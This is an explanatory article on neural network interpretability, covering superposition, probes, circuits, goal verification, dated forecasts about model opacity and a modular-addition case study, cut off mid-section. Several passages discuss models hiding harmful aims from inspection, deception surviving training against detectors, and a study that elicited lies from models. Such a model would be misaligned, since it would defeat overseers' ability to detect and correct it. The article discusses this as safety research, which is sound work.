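# Neural network interpretability: progress against early expectations about model opacity

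## What it means to call a neural network opaque

Neural network interpretability is research that tries to explain how trained neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through examples, so no programmer chooses them individually. The field now mainly studies large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for explanations in a network's internal parts and computations as well as in its inputs and outputs.

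People call a neural network opaque, or a black box, when they can see what it does but cannot explain how it does it. This is tolerable for many uses, but it becomes a problem when someone needs to know a capable system's aims, because a system with harmful aims could give the same answers in every test as one with harmless aims.

### Every number visible, the computation unexplained

Researchers call a network's adjustable numbers weights. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias, given the inputs 3 and 4, computes 6 − 4 = 2. Given 1 and 4, it computes −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, each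 feeding the next. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations, which vary with the input while the weights stay fixed.

Language models today are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Attention heads mainly carry information from one token's position to another's, while blocks of neurons mainly transform the information at a single position. Because these contributions are summed, researchers can split the residual stream at any layer into what each earlier component added.

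Whoever holds a neural network's weights can record every activation, change any of them and run the network again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But this access is not enough to understand the network, partly because nobody wrote the program, so there is no source code to consult. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

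Some of the numbers inside a network also have no meaning individually. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for this. Multiplying the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that read those lists by the inverse matrix, changes every number in between but leaves the network's outputs the same. Neurons are better candidates for meaningful units because ReLU acts on each one separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so one neuron's activation does not settle which of those things is present.

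### Features, probes, steering and circuits

If neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, the usual alternative is the feature, a property of the input or task that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "a bracket is still open". The definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider defining features as properties that people can understand, but object that a protein-folding network might rely on a chemical structure no chemist has described. They tentatively prefer to define a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in any sufficiently large network. Under a definition that doesn't require human understanding, a complete list of a network's features could include some that nobody can label.

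Most methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, or a fixed pattern across many neurons. The strength of the feature is then the inner product of the activations with that pattern, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

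A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one chosen property. If it works, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. Researchers can investigate whether it does by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or removing it and observing whether behaviour changes. They have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, though Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

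A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a recognisable step of computation. The standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated pattern. Given the tokens A B C A B, one attention head copies information about each token into the next position. A later head uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier B, which is C, and raises the probability that C comes next.

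### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation of why single neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks that had to compress a list of feature values into fewer neurons and then reconstruct the list. The network computes activations h = Wx from the feature values x, then reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a bias. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature.

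With three features and two neurons, the best arrangement for equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle. Feature one has the direction (1, 0), feature two has (−0.5, 0.87) and feature three has (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has length 1, and the inner product of any two is −0.5. That product would be zero if the directions were at right angles, but two dimensions have room for only two such directions. The non-zero product is the interference. The calculation below sets the bias to zero.

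| Feature values going in | Activations of the two neurons | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Two features at full strength are each recovered at half strength. If one feature is at half strength and another is at full strength, the weaker one reads as zero. All three at full strength leave the neurons in the same state as an input with no features.

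Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is present on one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs. If each is present half the time, that rises to 50%. Superposition is therefore associated with sparse features, which are rarely present.

Packing in more features causes a more harmful kind of interference. Five features in two neurons form a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions have an inner product of about +0.31, so a feature that is present produces a false reading of that size for each of its two absent neighbours. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the harm to these positive inner products. A negative bias can remove small false readings, but it also weakens the true ones somewhat. Larger networks have far more room for features,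 because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In the same triangle, the second neuron is polysemantic because it gives 0.87 for feature two and −0.87 for feature three. These features can be told apart by reading each sign (each "pole" of the neuron) separately. This does not work for the first neuron, whose negative pole gives −0.5 for both features, so its value alone cannot distinguish them.

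Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and researchers dispute how much of the polysemantic behaviour of real neurons it explains. If it does occur in these models, it poses a problem for safety. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get clean directions, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with less error. A feature that is active only in unusual circumstances, as a hidden aim might be, would plausibly be among those packed together.

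### Five senses of "understood"

Claims to have understood a network, or to have made one less opaque, can mean quite different things. Five of them need separate names.

| Sense | What the investigator can do | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Describe parts of the network correctly | The part responds to what the label names in fresh examples, and changing it has the effect the label implies |
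| Reproduction | Give an explanation that yields the network's own computation | The behaviour survives when only the parts named in the explanation keep working normally |
| Prediction | Say beforehand what the network will do on new inputs | Forecasts match outputs on inputs that played no part in building the explanation |
| Detection | Find a particular problem when it is there | Hits and false alarms on networks known to have the problem or to lack it |
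| Exclusion | Show that a problem is absent | A justified limit on the chance that the problem escaped the search |

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by its uses, chiefly the ability to predict behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". An investigator who could predict every output could also identify the harmful ones or rule them out. However, no one can test predictions on every input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research, notes that a "general" conclusion in this field typically means one that holds across the training data, without any guarantee that it holds for inputs far outside it.

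Explanations also tend to reproduce only part of a network's behaviour. Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network actually computes, by intervening on the network. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. The remainder may consist of backup mechanisms and rare cases, and a hidden problem would be in the rare cases. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish explaining why a model acted as it did on one example from reasoning about the model as a whole. They regard interference between features as a central obstacle to getting from the first to the second.

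A probe can reliably detect a property even when its builders don't know how the network computes it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites probes that kept at least 95% accuracy on conversations in which there was an incentive to lie. A feature's label, meanwhile, can be plausible even if the feature doesn't detect what the label describes. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game that elicited lies from 38 models, then examines two model sizes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Features that an automatic procedure had labelled as "deception" failed tests of whether they activated during lying and whether steering with them changed it. The unlabelled activations, taken in aggregate, did carry a usable signal in a separate insider-trading scenario.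 The study comes from a little-known group and needs repeating.

Barez and colleagues propose five scores for any interpretability method: whether it credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable its findings are, whether the components really cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. Most of these concern labelling and reproduction. The last covers whether people can predict outputs or repair errors. None measures exclusion, although their survey lists verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need internal analysis.

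### What goal verification would require

Goal verification means establishing, with known reliability, which aims a model pursues, including whether any are hidden and harmful. Behavioural tests cannot do this alone. They can show that a capability or tendency is present but not that it is absent, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues for examining a model's internals because the algorithms behind deceptive and honest behaviour should differ even when the outputs are the same.

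A method for detecting hidden problems in a model needs a known hit rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and an inspection never raises a false alarm but finds such a goal only half the time. A clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. With a 99% hit rate, a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. If the hit rate is unknown, a clean result can't be converted into a probability. The hit rate is also hard to determine, because investigators can measure it only on problems they already know about, most often ones they planted themselves.

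Correctly labelling many of a network's features is not enough to reveal its aims. The unlabelled features remain unexplained, and even an accurate label may be uninformative about aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that an advanced chat model probably has many concepts concerning its effect on users and their beliefs, most of them benign. A feature for deception would be active when the model reads a detective novel. To learn whether the model is itself deceiving someone, an investigator needs to know what the rest of the network does with that feature. An aim might also consist of a combination of many ordinary features, each correctly labelled.

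Ruling something out has its own logical difficulty, as the triangle shows. A probe that reads only the first neuron gives −0.5 for both feature two and feature three, so an investigator might conclude that the network does not tell them apart, even though the second neuron does. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contains a general proof that different probe readings show that the underlying representations differ, but identical readings show nothing unless the probe loses none of the representation it reads. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related practical point that interpretability may detect deceptive behaviour but "does not certify a lack thereof".

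The most direct approach is called enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues argue that claiming a model will *never* deliberately deceive requires something like a complete list of its features, so that each can be confirmed harmless. This would mean fully decomposing the model, interpreting each feature correctly, and having good grounds to think the method had missed nothing. In its April 2025 document, Google DeepMind judged that this was likely beyond the techniques of the time, and that interpretability in general was "very far from" the confidence needed to decide to deploy a model.

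The same document allows for a more modest approach. If developers can work out which situations matter most for a misaligned model, they could inspect it closely in those situations and skip the rest. The search would be much smaller, but it would cover only the dangers somebody had thought of in advance.

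## What was predicted about opacity, and by when

Most published predictions about opacity have no date. The few that do mostly have deadlines between the end of 2026 and 2028, so the evidence that will settle them is arriving now. The forecasters were also predicting different achievements. One good experiment could refute a pessimist who doubts that anyone can label a network's parts, but not one who doubts that anyone can rule out a hidden aim.

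### Black boxes, and explanations that must be wrong somewhere

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei writes that conventional wisdom for decades held that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes" and that understanding their inner workings was impossible. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, which made interpretability central to its plans from the start, so he has some interest in making the starting point look bleak. In the 1990s, several groups tried to extract readable rules from small trained networks, which suggests that not everyone thought the task impossible.

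The black-box view has no author or deadline as a prediction, and people hold a strong and a weak version of it. One fully explained network is enough to refute the strong version, that nobody can explain any trained network. The weak version covers only the largest networks of the day, and it can stay true as long as networks grow faster than interpretability methods improve.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the sceptical case much more sharply in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She criticised the common practice of training an unreadable model and then attaching an explanation to it, often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the explanation agreed with the original everywhere, she argued, it would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. So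 an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and a defendant or a patient cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

She gave an example from image recognition, where researchers often highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. In a photograph of a Siberian husky, the region highlighted for the answer "Siberian husky" looked much like the region highlighted for "transverse flute". The highlighting shows which pixels influenced the answer but not how the network used them.

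Rudin proposed using models that people can read from the outset, at least for decisions such as bail and parole. She argued that such models need not be less accurate. Her evidence included a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Her proposal has had little effect on language models, because nobody has a readable substitute of comparable ability.

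Her argument about explanations carries over better, though not completely. Mechanistic explanations differ from the kind she criticized because researchers build them from the network's own parts and test them by changing those parts. Such an explanation can be shorter than the network without being false if most of the network is irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. But the dilemma returns whenever the explanation covers only part of the behaviour, as circuits typically do, because people relying on it usually can't tell in advance which inputs it doesn't cover.

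### Yudkowsky's forecast of too little, too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long objected to neural networks as a basis for powerful AI because they were much harder to inspect than systems designed to be mathematically tractable. In September 2021 he answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an online chat, mostly from anonymous participants. When someone asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community, he wrote that Chris Olah, who had led interpretability work at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, "is going to get far too little done far too late".

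Yudkowsky expected that by the time a dangerous system existed, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern in the attention of layer 47, but would still need to know whether the system was plotting to kill them. In the previous section's terms, he predicted labelling without exclusion. He meant this partly as praise, since he also called Olah exceptional for doing work on a path to anything important.

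Yudkowsky named no year. He claimed that whatever safety research achieves over the next N years will be too little for the AI that exists N years from now, and that the outcome will be fatal. One participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that his critic probably expected AGI later and thought alignment easier, which is a fair account of where they differed. A method that adds a little understanding each year may be enough if AGI is forty years away, but probably not if it is five years away.

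Another participant doubted that a system could follow human wishes at every lower level of ability and then turn against them, and expected warning signs first. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently capable system with harmful aims would have reason to hide them, which is why inspecting its internals matters.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky added arguments that would apply even if interpretability went well. Three of them contain checkable claims.

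He argued that finding a harmful plan in a medium-strength system doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system without one. At best, he thought, one developer would stop because of the finding while a less careful competitor carried on.

He also argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes the thoughts better and partly makes them harder to detect. A small experiment can test this by training a model until a probe no longer detects deception, then measuring by other means whether the deception is gone.

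The broadest prediction came from Yudkowsky, who held that an AI's concepts are probably so foreign that they would not translate into human thinking even if researchers could read the numbers perfectly. A network whose important features mostly matched concepts people already have would count against this. So would a network with strange features that people could learn, as students learn quantum mechanics.

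### A market on finding something new

Yudkowsky later attached a date to a version of this claim on Manifold, a website where people trade play money on predictions and read the price as a probability. In his market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern...?*, traders bet on whether anyone will have decoded, inside a language model, a pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He chose 2006 as an arbitrary point before the rise of deep learning. The market's 789 traders have put the chance at 26%.

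The market's example of what falls short is an experiment that located a fact in GPT-J, an open language model. Researchers changed the model so that it treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. Yudkowsky accepted the finding but pointed out that a 1980s program could have stored the same fact as a line of symbols. The altered model could also give directions to the tower from Berlin, and nobody had decoded how.

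He ruled out several other discoveries in advance. A map of spatial coordinates inside a model would be a triumph but would not count, because video games used such maps long before 2006. An internal version of linear regression, of nearest-neighbour matching (classifying a case by its most similar known cases), or of learning algorithms that neuroscientists had already described would not count either. A clarification in January 2025 gave "being able to talk like a person" as an example of behaviour that a qualifying discovery might explain, since no earlier algorithm could do it.

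This test measures novelty, so it could resolve "no" even if interpretability had done very well. Suppose researchers explained every step by which a model answers geography questions, and each step was a kind of lookup or comparison found in a 2005 textbook. They would have reproduced a real computation, but the market would still resolve "no". It is also unclear whether a skilled judge would count a new combination of familiar operations as novel, since nearly any mechanism looks like one once decoded.

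The resolution also depends on Yudkowsky's personal judgment, so the 26% is an estimate of how he will rule and only indirectly an estimate of what researchers will find.

### What researchers expected users to know by 2028

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The survey was part of a series that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 could know the "true reasons" for a system's choices. They defined this as the system correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision itself was right.

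Of the 912 respondents who received the question, only 20% gave it better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely" (10 to 40%). The median rose to "even chance" for whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. This was an easier condition to meet, since only some systems had to qualify and the date was fifteen years later. Still, 69% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people.

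A chatbot that writes out its reasoning before it answers may not meet the definition, because the written steps may differ from the computation that produced the answer. Someone would have to compare the steps with the model's internals to show that they are the true reasons. The wording also leaves open how much must be right. A system that explains 70% of its choices correctly, without indicating which ones, might satisfy one reader of the question but would not satisfy Rudin.

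AI Impacts ran the next round of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, covers the round's forecasts of AI progress and risk but reports no new answers to the question about true reasons. Respondents did expect less time before machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, giving this a 50% chance by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 round.

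Neither date deserves much weight as it stands. When the new survey's organisers asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later, and they could not fully explain the gap. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they publish less in the venues that supplied the mailing list. These researchers also have the most access to the models that the 2028 question is about.

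### Olah's optimism and Hubinger's ladder

The optimists wrote few forecasts with dates, but they said what they expected to find. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out their case in *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), an account of conversations with Olah. The simplest use Olah saw for interpretability was to let developers examine a trained model before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. He also hoped the tools would lead people to design models with some understanding of what was going into them, instead of training them and seeing what came out.

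Hubinger reported Olah's view of how readability would change as models improved. Very simple models are easy to read, and somewhat stronger ones are harder because their concepts are confused. Models approaching human ability should develop crisper concepts, closer to the ones people use, and so become easier to read again. Beyond human ability, models may develop concepts that no person has, which would make them harder to read.

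This account disagrees with Yudkowsky about models of middling ability and roughly agrees with him about the most capable ones. Researchers could test it by comparing small and large models with the same tools, but it didn't say at what level of ability each turn would come. So if large models turn out to be less readable than small ones, they may not yet have reached the stage of crisp concepts, and if they turn out to be more readable, alien concepts may still appear as models become more capable.

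*Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, made three optimistic claims, which it described as speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks trained on different tasks.

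Their evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The group used several independent lines of evidence, including a hand-written circuit, to support the claim that some of its neurons detect curves at particular angles. One car-detecting neuron responds to windows near the top of an image region and wheels near the bottom. The group proposed a test for critics who thought such explanations were too easy to make up. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change, then make the edit and check.

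That makes each circuit checkable, unlike most claims about black boxes at the time. The general claims are less precise. The claim that features are the fundamental unit depends on what counts as a feature, which is unsettled, as the previous section showed. Universality would fail if separately trained networks solved the same task with unrelated parts, but *Zoom In* set neither a proportion of matching features that would decide the question nor a date.

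Hubinger's *A Transparency and Interpretability Tech Tree* (2022) gives the most useful account of how far there was to go. A tech tree, in strategy games, shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. Each of Hubinger's levels combines an ability with a degree of coverage. There are three abilities:

| Ability | What the tools must do | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
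| Inspection | Show what a finished model has learned | Checking a model before release |
| Training-process transparency | Show how training is changing the model, and why | Stopping a harmful tendency before the model is able to hide it |
| Robustness to training | Keep giving correct answers after developers train the model on the tools' own output | Using the tools to correct a model as well as examine it |

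The easiest degree of coverage is the best case, in which researchers can understand some parts of a model, typically parts they chose because they were tractable. The circuits work of the time was near this end. Next is the worst case for models that are not deceptive, where the tools must catch everything of the relevant kind. The hardest is the worst case for deceptive models, because training may have arranged their computations to look reassuring when inspected.

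Best-case inspection is the lowest level of transparency, and the highest is worst-case transparency for deceptive models that also survives training. A field can therefore advance quickly while goal verification stays out of reach. Finding a hundred new circuits, all of them correct, is progress at the lowest level, but moving up a level requires evidence about what the search missed.

Training-process transparency can avoid part of the problem, because a model that has not yet become deceptive can't hide the change from honest to deceptive. Watching the change may therefore be easier than inspecting the result, provided that the change is gradual enough to see and someone is looking in the right place. According to Yudkowsky's argument about detectors, robustness to training will be hard to achieve. Hubinger's tree gives an order but no dates, so it can't be used to judge whether progress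 is late, but a method that reached a high level without the ones below it would show that the order is wrong.

### Two deadlines in 2027

In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new OpenAI team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team would try within four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. They planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

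The team planned to validate an aligned system by automating the search for problematic behaviour and, separately, using interpretability to automate the search for problematic internals. It would then deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Automation would help because people cannot label and examine the parts of a very large network by hand.

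Yudkowsky had criticised the general idea in the 2021 chat, where a participant suggested that AI could help people check reasoning they couldn't check alone. He replied that an untrustworthy superintelligence could write explanations that fool its readers, so they would need some reason to trust it before reading them. OpenAI's plan partly avoids this problem by first aiming for a roughly human-level automated researcher. Whether that is enough depends on whether people can verify that researcher without relying on a system they trust even less.

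The four years end in July 2027. The announcement defined success unusually clearly, as evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved. That is a demanding test, although it depends on persuading people. The announcement set no separate standard for interpretability, so the team could have succeeded with weak tools for reading model internals or failed with good ones. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left, and no particular group is now responsible for meeting the deadline.

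In an April 2025 essay, Amodei stated a company goal and made a forecast of his own. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he called a true "MRI for AI".

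He wanted a "brain scan" of a leading model to have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards, and gaps in its abilities. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do. If they treated the model by training it on the scan's results, this cycle would need Hubinger's robustness to training.

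Amodei based his forecast on recent progress in tracing circuits and on an exercise in which several teams found a flaw that another team had deliberately put into a model. He acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small one might contain a billion or more. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has said that something like a brain scan is far from an understanding of how a network works. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because his forecast is about detecting problems, and a scan can detect a tumour that nobody can explain. Nanda's team moved away from full reverse-engineering as its main aim during 2025.

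Amodei's worry about timing resembles Yudkowsky's. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it arrived that soon, and his MRI arrived at the earliest date he predicted, the AI would come three or four years before the MRI. He proposed using export controls on chips to gain a year or two, which would not close that gap.

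The two men disagree about the value of partial success. Amodei thinks that every advance makes a good outcome somewhat more likely, because it lets people find and fix more problems. Yudkowsky thinks that even when people can partly read a system that is dangerous enough to matter, they still don't know how to make it safe. A method that finds three hidden goals out of four would encourage Amodei but hardly change Yudkowsky's view.

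### Which predictions an outcome could refute

The table sets each claim against evidence that would tell on it.

| Claim | Deadline | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks are unreadable black boxes | None | Repeated failure even on tiny networks | One trained network explained in full |
| Rudin, 2019: after-the-fact explanations are unreliable | None | Plausible explanations that fail when researchers intervene on the model | Explanations with a known error rate and known places of failure |
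| Olah, 2019: readability recovers as models near human ability | None | The same tools work better on stronger models | Steady decline across all sizes |
| *Zoom In*, 2020: features, circuits, universality | None | Matching circuits in separately trained networks | Networks that solve one task with unrelated parts |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: transparency comes too late | Before dangerous AGI | Many labels, no verified aims, rapidly improving AI | Reliable goal verification on the strongest models |
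| Yudkowsky, 2022: internal concepts are alien | None | Important features that resist every human description | Important features that people can name or learn |
| Manifold market: a decoded pattern new since 2006 | End of 2026 | A decoded mechanism behind an ability unique to modern models | Only mechanisms of older kinds |
| Survey, 2023: users unlikely to know true reasons | 2028 | Explanations that differ from the internal computation | Typical systems whose explanations pass internal checks |
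| OpenAI, 2023: core alignment problems solved | July 2027 | Broad agreement among researchers that the evidence suffices | No such agreement |
| Amodei, 2025: tools reliably detect most problems | 2027 | High hit rates on problems unknown to the investigators | Low or unmeasured hit rates |
| Amodei, 2025: a true "MRI for AI" | 2030 to 2035 | Dependable diagnosis of very advanced models | Its absence in 2035 |

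Hubinger's tree is omitted because it is more a map than a forecast. Several of the other predictions are nearly as hard to refute. The weaker form of the black-box view holds as long as some larger model remains unexplained. Olah's curve fits almost any trend until someone specifies the turning points. Defenders of *Zoom In* can always attribute failed tests of its claims about features and circuits to researchers picking the wrong features, and they can narrow its universality claim to whichever features do recur.

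Most evidence also can't count against Yudkowsky's forecast that interpretability will come too late. Failure to verify the aims of current systems fits the forecast, and if someone does verify them, he can reply that these are not yet the systems he was worried about. That reply may well be correct, but it means that only a successful check on a dangerously capable model would count against him, and the check would have to come before the catastrophe he predicts. Evidence could more easily prove his 2022 list wrong, especially on training against detectors.

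Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2024 that the field could make better predictions when he published probabilities for specific results in a forthcoming Anthropic paper on features.

Amodei's goal has a date, but its terms are imprecise. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, less than three months away, or its end. "Reliably" has no rate attached. "Model problems" could mean the problems developers already test for or all the problems a model has, and "most" has a definite meaning only for the first group, because only those problems can be counted. A more precise version would have an independent team plant problems in a frontier model, with the required hit rate and the acceptable false-alarm rate set in advance.

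Even then, "most" is a weak standard for goal verification. A method that finds 51% of hidden goals meets it, but a clean result from that method would be barely more reassuring than one from the inspection in the previous section, which missed half.

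## Small networks explained in full

Fully explaining one network, however small, would refute the strong black-box view. Some attempts in the 1990s partly succeeded. Barez and colleagues cite work that recovered finite-state machines (simple diagrams of states and the moves between them) from small networks that read sequences. The most thorough modern explanation, from January 2023, is of a transformer that only performs addition.

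### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on addition modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

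The network soon memorised its training sums but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose steeply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorising the training sums couldn't have given it the answers to unseen ones, so it must have learned a general method.

The method treats numbers as angles. For a number t, the network represents cos(wt) and sin(wt), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a total that passes a full turn wraps round just as a sum wraps round at 113. The attention heads and neurons combine the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

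cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score close to the sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over a few frequencies w. When c is the correct answer, the angle is zero at every frequency, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table uses the example 50 + 80 to show why one frequency would not be enough. It gives each frequency equal weight, which is a simplification.

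| Frequency k | Score for 17 (correct) | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 barely separates 25 from 17, because they are 8 apart and 8 × 14 is 112, one short of the 113 that make a full circle. But frequencies 35 and 52 both give 25 a lower score than 17, so the total scores are far apart.

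Nanda and colleagues compared this account with the network's outputs, about 1.4 million scores across all inputs and candidate answers. A formula with five adjustable coefficients explained 95% of the variance in these scores. Simple formulas that each used a single frequency also described 433 of the 512 neurons well.

A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the group replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values their formulas gave. The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was, on balance, noise.

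This comes close to reproduction in the sense defined earlier, and over every possible input. It identifies the algorithm and is enough to refute the strong black-box view. It doesn't account for every number in the network, since 79 neurons fit the formulas less well.

The group also used the explanation to look back over training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. The rotation method grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Hubinger's training-process transparency could give a warning in cases like this, where a slow internal change precedes a sudden change in behaviour. However, the group knew which frequencies to watch only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they said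 they could not predict when such a jump would come.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other operations with a similar algebraic structure, and other researchers have turned explanations of small networks into proofs about the networks' accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same kind of identities in an image-generating network (a diffusion model) that had learned modular addition from pictures.

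### A different algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that not all networks trained on modular addition learn rotation. They trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which cannot vary with the input. Both arranged the numbers in circles. The one with ordinary attention used rotation, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, but the one with constant attention learned a different algorithm.

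The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which attention can do if it varies with the input. Without such attention, the network averaged the two points and worked from the midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The sum 7 + 9 makes 16, which is also 4 on the clock, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All the pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This algorithm is called Pizza because the lines cut the circle into slices.

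Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formula for the scores shows the same problem:

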